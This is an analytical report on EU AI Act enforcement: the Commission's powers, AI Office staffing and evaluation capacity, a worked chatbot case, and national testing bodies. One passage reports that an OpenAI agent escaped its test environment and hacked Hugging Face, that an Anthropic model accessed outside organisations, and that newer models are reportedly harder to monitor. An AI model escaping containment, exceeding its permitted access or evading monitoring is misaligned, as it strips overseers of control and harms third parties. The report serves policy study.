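| Evaluation (Article 92) | the information on compliance is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating systemic risk | only to check compliance |
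| Order to comply (Article 93) | the provider falls short of its basic duties | yes |
| Order to reduce risk (Article 93) | an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk | in principle |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | the Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | apparently |
| Fine (Article 101) | an intentional or negligent breach | yes |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | the Scientific Panel suspects an EU-level risk, or that the model meets the systemic-risk conditions | yes |

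The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and formal powers as reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Commission would also have trouble using its compliance powers against ALIA-40B or EuroLLM-9B before August 2027, the deadline for these older models.

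#### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance, even when it does not suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

A public developer that relies on the open-source exemption has little formal documentation to hand over. The Commission could still ask how much compute the training took, or whether the developer uses registration data commercially, since the answers determine which duties apply. The Commission would struggle to justify asking about chemical weapons, because a provider below the systemic-risk tier has no duty to test for that risk.

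The Commission can get around this limit through the Scientific Panel. If the panel shows that it needs information for its tasks, the Commission can request it from any provider of a general-purpose model. The panel's tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks and advising on how to classify models, according to the European Commission.

#### Evaluations and access

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. It can evaluate any general-purpose model for compliance if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, but only in models already classified as posing them. In both cases, the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

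A compliance check of a public model below that tier might cover whether it reproduces copyrighted text. The AI Office could perhaps also measure the model's capabilities. Since the 10^25 FLOP threshold is only a presumption, officials could argue that they need those measurements to find out whether the provider should have notified them. A provider well below the threshold would probably contest that.

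Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission's access can include the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that it cannot watch the tests.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. It must consider whether they share staff, management or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. This could make it harder to find suitable experts for public models. OpenEuroLLM alone has 20 partners, including some of Europe's main academic groups in the field, and many of the people best able to test Prelude work for one of them. The Commission can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, but they have to meet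 the same standard.

The AI Office hardly needs these access rules to test an open-weight model, which it can download. But the Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92. An informal test could give the Commission a reason to designate the model or open a formal evaluation, but could not by itself support such an order.

#### Corrective measures

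Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission require any provider to meet its basic duties, for example by publishing a missing training-data summary. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider of a systemic-risk model can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

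The clause on restriction and recall does not mention systemic risk or require an evaluation. Read literally, it covers even a small public model, provided the measure is "necessary and appropriate". But a recall would be hard to defend in court if the model's provider had broken no rule.

In urgent cases the Commission can also impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and initial evidence that the provider has infringed the Act. A provider below the stricter tier does not infringe the Act merely because its model gives a dangerous answer.

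#### Fines

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each information request or other investigative step restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. A university could therefore face a fine long after its research grant had ended.

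#### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel has 60 members. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows it to send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the stricter tier. The first ground covers any general-purpose model, so an alert is the clearest formal way to raise concerns about a public model below the threshold.

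An alert needs the votes of a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means 31 if all seats are filled. The alert must also state the facts and reasons behind it. The panel therefore needs evidence before it can issue one, and if nobody has a duty to test a model, someone has to volunteer that evidence. The Commission may act on an alert but does not have to.

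### The first requests

The AI Office made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. They fell into two groups, which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In one group, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about security and safety, including how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

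Questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered earlier informal questions.

No public developer is known to have received a request, although Virkkunen did not name the recipients. The security questions were hardly relevant to public models, which are all below the stricter tier, but a public developer could have received the copyright questions. Among the four main projects, EuroLLM would be the most plausible recipient, because the Apertus team had already published its summary and OpenEuroLLM had not yet released Prelude. EuroLLM's 22B model has been subject to the duties since December 2025. However, Euractiv describes the recipients as companies, and EuroLLM's likely provider is a university institute.

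The Commission then addressed incidents in which an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which runs the best-known repository for open models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

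By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, as the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) notes.

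In a follow-up request in November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

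So far, the AI Office has concentrated on the strongest models and on companies that skipped a visible duty. That is a reasonable use of limited staff, but it means the Office has not yet used its powers on a public model below the stricter tier.

### National authorities

National supervision is further behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was 2 August 2025. This is the latest official count from the European Parliament's research service, and it appears in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

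The figure is an imperfect measure of readiness, because a country may have chosen its authorities without notifying the Commission of a contact point, and others have probably caught up since March. The member states compared their experience of market surveillance at an AI Board meeting in November, so at least some had begun doing it.

A country without a contact point cannot use the procedure for asking the AI Office to act on a suspected breach in a system it supervises. Under that procedure, a national authority sends a reasoned request through the contact point, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act.

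### A worked case

Suppose a ministry in an EU country runs a chatbot that answers questions about permits. A contractor built it on a 70-billion-parameter public model from a university in another member state. Training the model took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. The model is free and open, and the university has published a training-data summary and a copyright policy. Researchers at a second university then find that the chatbot explains how to make a toxic gas after some rephrasing of the request.

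The researchers should tell the ministry and the developer first, because both can act without a legal order. The ministry can switch the chatbot off or filter out questions about chemistry, which might take a day. The developer can publish new weights with better refusals, which might take some weeks.

If the ministry does nothing, the researchers can complain to the national market surveillance authority. The AI Office has no exclusive competence over the chatbot, because the chatbot and the model have different providers. The ministry is the provider of the chatbot, since it had the system built and runs it under its own name, and the university is the provider of the model.

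The authority can test the chatbot but may find that the ministry has broken no rule. A chatbot about permits is probably not a high-risk system, so the Act's main requirement is that it tell people they are talking to an AI. Article 79 lets the authority evaluate a system that seems to endanger health or safety. But if the system complies with the Act, the authority can order changes under Article 82 only if the system is high-risk. A chatbot that helped decide who received benefits would be high-risk, but the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

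The authority can ask the Commission under Article 88 to look at the model. The faster procedure in Article 75, which requires the AI Office to supply relevant information about a model within 30 days, covers only investigations of high-risk systems, so the authority cannot use it here. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate route for the ministry. The ministry would have to allege that the developer had breached its duties, and the developer seems to have met them.

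The AI Office can download the model, repeat the researchers' test and ask the developer about its training compute. If the answers confirm that the model is below the threshold and qualifies for the open-source exemption, the Office has no breach to fine or correct.

The researchers can also send their evidence to members of the **Scientific Panel**, whose response would depend largely on what the chatbot explained. Instructions found in any chemistry textbook would bring a ministry bad publicity but would hardly be a risk at EU level. If the chatbot gave a workable route to a nerve agent, that would be an EU-level risk, and a majority of the panel might well vote for an alert.

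The Commission could then try to designate the model as a systemic-risk model, but it would struggle to meet the legal test if the model was two years behind the most advanced ones. If the designation succeeded, the AI Office could evaluate the model for systemic risk and order the developer to reduce that risk.

Before the case got that far, each authority could easily find that it had no grounds to act. The national authority could correctly conclude that the problem lies in a model it has no power over, and the AI Office could correctly conclude that the developer has complied with its duties and that the model is not in the stricter tier. Neither would have to fully test the model's chemistry capabilities.

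The contractor might also have caused the problem, since fine-tuning on permit questions can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. The developer could then say that its own version refuses the request, and the contractor would normally have no duties as a model provider because its fine-tuning falls far below the one-third limit for modifiers.

Open weights make this dispute fairly easy to settle, because the researchers can ask the original model and the chatbot the same questions. If only the chatbot answers, the complaint belongs with the national authority. If both answer, the researchers have evidence for the AI Office too, and they should check the other products built on the model.

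The developer of a model above the threshold would have had to assess chemical risks before release, and the AI Office could go straight to evaluating the model for systemic risk.

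## The AI Office's capacity to evaluate models

The AI Safety unit, the part of the AI Office that would evaluate a model for systemic risk, had 38 staff in July 2026, not all of them technical. The same people also deal with the leading commercial developers. The Office therefore borrows expertise from other bodies and has to choose which models to examine first.

### How many people work on models

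*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the most detailed count, from a Commission official. The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in the regulation and compliance unit and 38 in the AI Safety unit. The other 73, half the Office, worked on subjects such as robotics and innovation policy.

The table shows how the Office has grown. The earliest figures are from an article by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament. Those for autumn 2025 are from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and those for June 2026 are from Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

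| Date | Whole AI Office | Staff enforcing the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| around the end of 2024 | about 85 | about 30 |
| autumn 2025 | more than 125 | no figure |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | over 40 in the AI Safety unit alone |
| late July 2026 | 145 | 72 (34 in compliance, 38 in AI Safety) |
| during 2027, if the budget allows | no figure | about 40 more |

Other published figures for the AI Safety unit are close to 38. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 two days before Soares's article appeared. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the New York Times put it at about 40 in September. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for the compliance and AI Safety units combined, one fewer than the sum of the official's figures. Arrivals and departures, or different ways of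 counting trainees and staff on loan, could explain these small differences.

The Commission wants 38 more posts, which are easy to confuse with the 38 existing staff. Soares makes clear that the Commission had only proposed these posts and that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget, although ABC News reported on 31 July that the Office was expanding by 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract jobs for 2027 on the same condition, so the two figures probably refer to the same expansion.

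Only some of those 40 people would test models. The Commission is recruiting lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists, and it will divide them between the compliance and AI Safety units. It has not published how many of each it wants.

The number of people who can test a model today is also uncertain. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June that most of the AI Safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit has just over 40 people, so at least 21 have such backgrounds. Some of them may never have tested a language model for dangerous capabilities, since those from cybersecurity may have spent their careers protecting networks.

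According to the job advertisement, technology specialists may build tools and benchmarks and run evaluations, but may also investigate infringements, follow the market and deal with companies and governments.

### Why hiring is slow

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. In autumn 2025, Transformer found that the Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. These are good salaries in most professions, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave managers little room to offer a strong candidate more.

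Recruits must also be EU citizens, which excludes most of the British, American and Canadian researchers who work on AI safety. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small. Many of the Europeans who are in demand have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

The Commission also wants a balance of nationalities among its staff. This preference is at least partly written down, since the European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), a July 2026 vacancy notice for the compliance unit, refers to a list of underrepresented member states. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, doubted that any fixed rule required the balance and thought it was more likely an unstated political wish.

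The hiring procedure puts people off. Applicants for the 2027 jobs had to register in a general database for EU contract staff and fill in a separate form by 8 September 2026. Those who look like a good match may have to sit a computer-based multiple-choice test before an interview. They also need a satisfactory command of a second EU language, so an Irish engineer who speaks only English is ineligible. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited.

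Successful applicants get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. That is a poor offer for someone with a permanent job elsewhere. The six-year limit also means the Office will lose many of its evaluators just as they become experienced, unless it finds them another kind of post.

Two senior posts stayed empty for a long time. When the Office opened in mid-2024, it had no head of AI safety or chief scientific adviser and expected to announce both no earlier than that summer, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy, became head of AI safety about 18 months later (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The safety unit therefore had no permanent head while experts were drafting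 the Code of Practice and when the duties for models took effect.

The European Commission took about two years to fill the post of Lead Scientific Adviser. By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford. His job covers innovation and adoption as well as testing and evaluating models, so he will not spend all his time on safety.

Both posts are now filled, and the main problem is the number of staff below them. In autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to at least 160. Seven months after that deadline it had 145. In November 2025 it also planned to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and manage a regulatory sandbox (a supervised environment for trying out AI products), according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized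 operations*.

The Office has still attracted some strong people. The AI Safety unit's first member, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and others came from Google and UK AISI, the British government's testing institute. At least two people left the AI Office for UK AISI in 2025.

### Comparison with the UK

UK AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. That was two to four times as many technical staff as the AI Safety unit had a year later, depending on how large the unit's technical "majority" is. UK AISI started with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, cited by Transformer. At the exchange rates of the time, UK AISI's funding was about two and a half times as large.

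UK AISI can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, and it can pay more than the British civil service normally does. It has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 (about $88,000 to $196,000). The low tax on EU salaries narrows the pay gap between the AI Office and UK AISI but probably does not close it for senior researchers. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, also credits its freedom from much of the usual government bureaucracy.

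The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office because its staff spend much of their time on legal work, while UK AISI enforces no law and can concentrate on testing and research. This legal work also widens the gap in testing capacity, because the AI Office has fewer technical people and gives them more to do besides testing.

The AI Office does, however, have powers that UK AISI lacks. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and that the institute could not require it to. The AI Office can require access once a model is on the EU market. This power matters little for open-weights public models, for which the number of skilled testers matters much more. UK AISI is currently better equipped than the AI Office to test Apertus thoroughly, although it is not responsible for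 doing so.

### What the Office borrows

The AI Office can make up for part of the shortage by hiring contractors. The Commission has planned a contract of about €9 million for outside safety evaluations. At the top of the Office's advertised pay range, that would pay one person for nearly 90 years. It will buy much less work from contractors, who also charge for equipment, overheads and profit, but it could still add considerably to what a unit of 38 can do.

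Outside contractors are especially useful for work that the Office needs only occasionally, since it could hardly keep a specialist in every type of weapon busy. The Office still needs enough expertise of its own to set the task and to notice when a contractor has tested a model badly.

The Joint Research Centre is part of the Commission, so the AI Office can have the centre's scientists help design tests without issuing a tender. But the centre works for the whole Commission, including on subjects unrelated to AI.

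The Scientific Panel has 60 members, more than the AI Safety unit has staff, and first met shortly before enforcement began. According to Uuk, its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. The members do not work for the Commission, so the Office cannot count them as extra evaluators. They are better placed to advise on methods or review a worrying result than to spend weeks running tests.

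ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the directorate-general that contains the AI Office and that directorate's cybersecurity unit, according to Pisonero Hernández. Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, a model whose ability to carry out cyberattacks had alarmed governments. The EU is probably better prepared to test for cyber offence than for any other main risk, because of ENISA's help and the AI Safety unit's own strength in this field. No equivalent EU agency specialises in loss of control or in manipulation by AI.

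### Scoring external evaluators

Providers and the external evaluators they bring in under the Code of Practice will do most of the testing for systemic risk. A provider chooses its evaluator and usually pays for the work, so it might prefer one that asks few difficult questions. The AI Office is trying to reduce this problem by developing a scoring system for evaluators.

The Office presented a first proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. It had selected 20 organisations with experience of evaluating general-purpose models and their systemic risks, and experts from 19 attended. As the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains, the system would score evaluators on two things:

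- **Qualification.** The evaluator needs expertise in the risk it is testing for and the practical skill to run a good evaluation.
- **Independence.** The provider must not be able to influence the evaluator through management, money or operations.

A firm of excellent biologists could be well qualified to judge a model's advice on pathogens but score badly on independence if most of the firm's income came from the model's developer. Workshop participants also spent much of their time on financial and managerial independence, and suggested criteria for scoring both.

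The Office published its answers to the participants on 21 October. They are not a binding standard, and the Office may change its views as the field develops. A published scoring system could still affect behaviour, because providers would know in advance which evaluators the Office was likely to trust, and the Office could spend its time on the reports it trusted least.

In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) thinks independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models are even scarcer than the AI Office's own staff. If the Office sets strict qualification requirements for evaluators, more providers may be able to say that they looked for a suitable one and found none. The Code accepts this explanation if the provider made reasonable efforts to find one.

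The requirements concern evaluators of systemic-risk models, so they don't yet bind the public developers. If Apertus crossed the systemic-risk threshold, its developers could look for an evaluator at another university, but they would need to take care that the evaluator was independent, because the groups that know most about multilingual models often share grants, supercomputers and former students.

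### Embedded evaluations

An ordinary external evaluator gets access to a model for a limited time and sees what the provider decides to share. In an embedded evaluation, independent evaluators get employee-like access to the provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over a longer period. They can find out, for example, whether the provider ran a test five times and reported only the best result, or whether it uses a more capable model internally than it has released.

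The AI Office has not yet decided how such evaluations should work. On 27 November 2026 it invited proposals for an online workshop in January 2027. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks what extra qualifications embedded evaluators need and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade them. It also asks whether evaluators should see training data, monitoring systems and incident records, and who settles a dispute when they want to widen an investigation.

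Deciding what to publish may be the hardest question. Companies have legitimate secrets, and some findings about weapons would be dangerous to publish. But if a provider can remove anything it likes, readers can't tell a clean report from a censored one. The Office suggests that reports could indicate what the provider removed and whether the removals affect the conclusions.

Evaluators who spend months inside a company may also come to see things its way, or hope for a job there. The Office mentions rotating evaluators and imposing a cooling-off period as possible safeguards, but does not specify what the period would cover. Both measures would require more people from a small pool.

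Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to Martino Lena. This would avoid relying on evaluators who depend on a provider for income, but the AI Office would have to supply the staff. Placing two people at each of ten companies would require more than half of the AI Safety unit's current staff.

Embedding evaluators makes less sense for publicly funded models, because their developers already publish much of what an evaluator would want to see. The main benefits would be talking to the team and testing unreleased versions. A visit of a few weeks before each major release might be enough, and a university would probably agree to one more readily than a company with trade secrets.

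### The case for a larger Office

Voss wanted more than 200 people to implement the AI Act's rules, at a time when about 30 did so. Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, later recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech news item, attributes the same target to an open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts. Because the target is for staff who supervise models, it should be compared with the 72 people in the compliance and AI Safety units, not the Office's total of 145.

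A rough calculation shows why 72 may be too few. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes three specialists six weeks for each of the four risks that providers must always assess. Each model would then take 72 person-weeks. If the AI Safety unit has 25 technical people who each work 44 weeks a year, it has 1,100 person-weeks, enough for about 15 models if they do nothing else. Tens of models are expected to cross the systemic-risk threshold, and the unit's staff also have to read providers' reports, meet providers regularly and follow up incidents.

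The AI Office's workload is also growing because the Digital Omnibus gave it many more AI systems to supervise. Christoph contrasts the Office with the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team had more staff and could draw on years of experience with competition cases.

According to Uuk, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 about a related weakness. They argued that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims about training compute and test results. Such checks require skilled people, though outsiders can already make many of them on public models.

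The Commission has responded to its critics by asking for more posts and pointing to what it already has. It proposed the 38 extra staff so that the Office could "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks". It also says that the Office has built up the structures and skills it needs to use its powers. Virkkunen gave the figures for June in reply to Piotr Müller, a member of the European Parliament, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models.

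The planned expansion would help but would not meet the target of 160. If the Commission filled all 40 contract jobs in 2027 and nobody left, the two units would have about 112 people, which is optimistic given the Office's hiring record. The Commission doesn't have to repeat every test, since the Act puts the main burden on providers. But it must be able to recognise a bad test and to run its own when it doubts the provider.

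Martino Lena argues that more evaluators alone would not solve the problem, because they would still judge providers by standards the providers had chosen. In its capability tests for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI counted a refusal to answer as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious, but it reflects a preference for one kind of error over another and is not purely technical. Lena wants the Office to maintain a public list of the points at which providers make such judgements, so that it can compare them. The list seems a useful addition to a larger staff but hardly a substitute, since the Office would still need people to make the comparisons.

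### Which models come first

With so few people, the Office has to set priorities. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise a July open letter urging firm enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no visible accident had yet occurred. A Commission official said the Office would keep up a constructive dialogue with providers while watching the market and any concerns from national regulators and citizens.

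Under either approach, a public model below the systemic-risk threshold is a low priority. The compliance unit may check that its provider has published a training-data summary and a copyright policy. The AI Safety unit would probably look at the model only if it received worrying evidence. AI Founders expects enforcement in general to work this way for now, and considers complaints a greater risk for companies than random audits.

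This order is mostly right. A model that trails the best ones by two years is unlikely to give an attacker anything new, and testing it takes time away from testing a model that can break into company networks. But the Office would have to assume the lag without checking it, even though someone else could later narrow it by fine-tuning the model.

A quick screening test would cost the Office very little. If the four GPUs needed for Apertus 70B produced 1,000 tokens a second in total, the model could answer 10,000 benchmark questions, at 1,000 tokens each, in under three hours. One engineer could test every major European public model on the same biology, chemistry and hacking questions soon after release, then compare the scores with those of open models already widely available.

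Fine-tuning the model first, to see how much stronger it could become, would take days or weeks rather than hours, but it is still far cheaper than a full evaluation. If the model scored no higher than the leading open models, that would be a good reason to stop testing, since it would add little to what an attacker could already download. If it scored surprisingly high, a specialist would need to examine the answers, and the AI Safety unit would have to reassign one from work on a commercial model or pay a contractor.

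## France's INESIA and other national evaluation bodies

France's national institute for testing AI, INESIA, has no power to enforce the AI Act's rules for models, but it can test public models such as ALIA and Apertus because anyone can download them. Most of the other countries that fund public models have concentrated on supervising AI products. In several of them, the people who know how to test a language model work for organisations that also train one.

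### How INESIA is set up

The French government launched INESIA (the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle) on 31 January 2025, days before an international AI summit in Paris. The prime minister's foreword to *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), by the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, calls it a first in Europe. It was the first only in the EU, as Britain had set up its institute in 2023. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, reports that no other EU country was setting up an AI safety institute or belonged in its own right to the international network of such institutes.

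INESIA brings together four existing bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing
- PEReN, a government team of data scientists that helps regulators examine digital platforms

Two government bodies lead INESIA jointly: the SGDSN, which coordinates defence and security policy for the prime minister, and the DGE, the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise.

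Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) confirms that INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot hire staff or sign contracts in its own name. A company that wanted to show it an unreleased model would need an agreement with one of its four members or with the French state.

The members have considerable testing experience between them. LNE (2025) reports that it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems for uses including language processing, image processing and robotics. ANSSI's expertise is relevant to cyber offence. None of the members specialises in biological or chemical weapons, although the SGDSN could presumably ask defence laboratories for help.

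Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, says INESIA differs from other countries' safety institutes because it works within the AI Act and covers every kind of AI system the Act regulates. INESIA is to develop measurements and test procedures for Articles 8 to 15, which set the requirements for high-risk systems. Much of this work would help an authority check a program that sorts job applicants, but would not show whether a general-purpose model can help someone attack a computer network.

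### Money and staff

The government set aside €36 million for INESIA, about four times what the AI Office plans to spend on its contract for outside safety evaluations. By 30 June 2025, five months after INESIA's launch, the government had not committed or paid out any of this money, or chosen an organisation to manage it. The Cour des comptes lists INESIA with six other programmes for trustworthy, energy-efficient and embedded AI, and the government had already committed the full budgets of those six.

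In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). This looks like the programme that Le Voyer had described as one of INESIA's tasks. Both budgets come from France 2030, a state investment plan, but it is unclear whether the €13.5 million is part of the €36 million.

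An investment plan is a poor source of money for permanent staff because it eventually ends. The SGDSN's ordinary budget might be a better source, but INESIA has no line of its own in the 2026 spending table in *Direction de l'action du gouvernement*, a French Senate opinion (Cadic and Vallet, 2025). The table does include €154.9 million for the SGDSN's other activities, which could cover some of INESIA's costs.

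It is hard to establish how many people work on INESIA because its members employ them all. One member, ANSSI, was due to grow from 656 posts to 668 in 2026, but Cadic and Vallet link the increase to the national cybersecurity strategy and new EU cybersecurity rules. Most of ANSSI's staff protect networks and respond to attacks, so its headcount is a poor guide to how many people could test a language model.

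### The tests so far

INESIA's most visible early project was a public ranking of language models by their performance in French. Inria built it with the government's AI coordinator, the model repository Hugging Face, LNE and GENCI, the agency that provides supercomputers for French research. The ranking uses questions from the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving exam, and French versions of an instruction-following test and the science test GPQA. It helps French public bodies choose a model, but a high score on baccalaureate questions does not show whether a model is dangerous.

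France also took part in the international network's 2025 exercise on testing AI agents, with the European Commission and seven other countries. Of the two parts, Singapore's institute led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the one on cybersecurity. The participants ran open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents reliably and did not aim to rank the models. The network has also run joint tests in several languages.

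This is useful practice for a new institute, especially because agents are harder to test than chatbots, but it is far from a full evaluation of a public model.

### What INESIA can do with a model

Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for models, so INESIA cannot order a developer to hand over a model or answer questions. But it could fine-tune Apertus 70B and publish the results without asking its Swiss developers. If it found something alarming, it could send the evidence to the AI Office or the Scientific Panel.

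INESIA, like UK AISI, needs the provider's consent to evaluate a closed model. A French company such as Mistral might cooperate more readily with a French institute than with a foreign one. But a company that can refuse access can also set conditions, for example on what the institute may publish.

The AI Office could also appoint experts from INESIA's members to evaluate a model on its behalf, and they would work under the Commission's powers. The Office would check for recent contracts with providers, which could be a problem for LNE because it tests and certifies products for companies. The Office would also have to check Inria's contracts, since Inria works with AI companies.

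INESIA's role in supervising AI systems is less settled. Under a plan from September 2025, the consumer protection authority, the DGCCRF, would coordinate 17 sector regulators, with technical help from ANSSI and PEReN. Glacis (2026), a guide for companies, described INESIA in April as a coordination body without a statutory role and the bill naming France's authorities as pending. Agent Liability (2026), another guide for companies, describes the draft bill as withdrawn and the designation of authorities as still incomplete in June. In either case, France set up INESIA to advise its regulators before it had finished designating them.

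### Spain, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland

The table compares France with five other EU countries that fund public models. The supervisors shown for France, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland are those named in government or regulators' plans from 2024 to 2026.

| Country | Public model | Supervisor of AI systems | Relevant testing expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Lucie | DGCCRF and sector regulators | INESIA's four members |
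| Spain | ALIA | AESIA | Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which builds ALIA |
| Germany | Teuken | Federal Network Agency | BSI for security; Fraunhofer IAIS, which helped build Teuken |
| Italy | Minerva | National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) | ACN for security; universities |
| Netherlands | GPT-NL | data protection authority and digital infrastructure inspectorate | data protection authority, for finished chatbots |
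| Poland | PLLuM | a new AI commission | NASK, which helped build PLLuM |

Spain created AESIA, an agency in A Coruña that solely supervises AI, by royal decree in August 2023, before the AI Act was final. AESIA oversees AI systems and has helped run a scheme in which companies test high-risk products under supervision. It has no authority over the ALIA model itself. Spain's best-equipped team for testing ALIA is probably at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which trained it.

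Germany's government plans to give most supervision of AI systems to the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecoms, energy and post. But the technical expertise is largely at the BSI, the federal cybersecurity office, which studies attacks on language models and publishes security criteria for AI services. This expertise is relevant to cyber offence and to how easily someone can bypass a model's safeguards, but much less relevant to manipulation or biological weapons.

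Italy's AI law of September 2025 gives the supervision of AI systems to ACN, its cybersecurity agency. A second agency, AgID, oversees the bodies that certify high-risk products. Unlike the French and German arrangements, this puts legal powers and some technical skill in one agency. But ACN's powers cover only AI systems, and it also has to protect Italy's networks.

The Dutch data protection authority has shown how much a national regulator can learn about models without any power over them. Before the October 2025 election, it tested whether four chatbots could give voting advice. It gave them profiles of voters whose views matched a particular party and compared their answers with those of established voting guides. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than half of cases. The authority did not need the models' weights or their developers' help, but it could not tell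 whether the bias came from the models or from the instructions and search tools that the companies had added.

Poland planned a new commission to supervise AI systems. Some of the country's technical expertise is at NASK, a state research institute that runs one of Poland's cyber emergency teams. NASK researchers have built tests of how safely models respond in Polish, so the institute could evaluate models as well as systems. But NASK also belongs to the consortium that developed PLLuM, and it leads the follow-up project to bring the model into public services.

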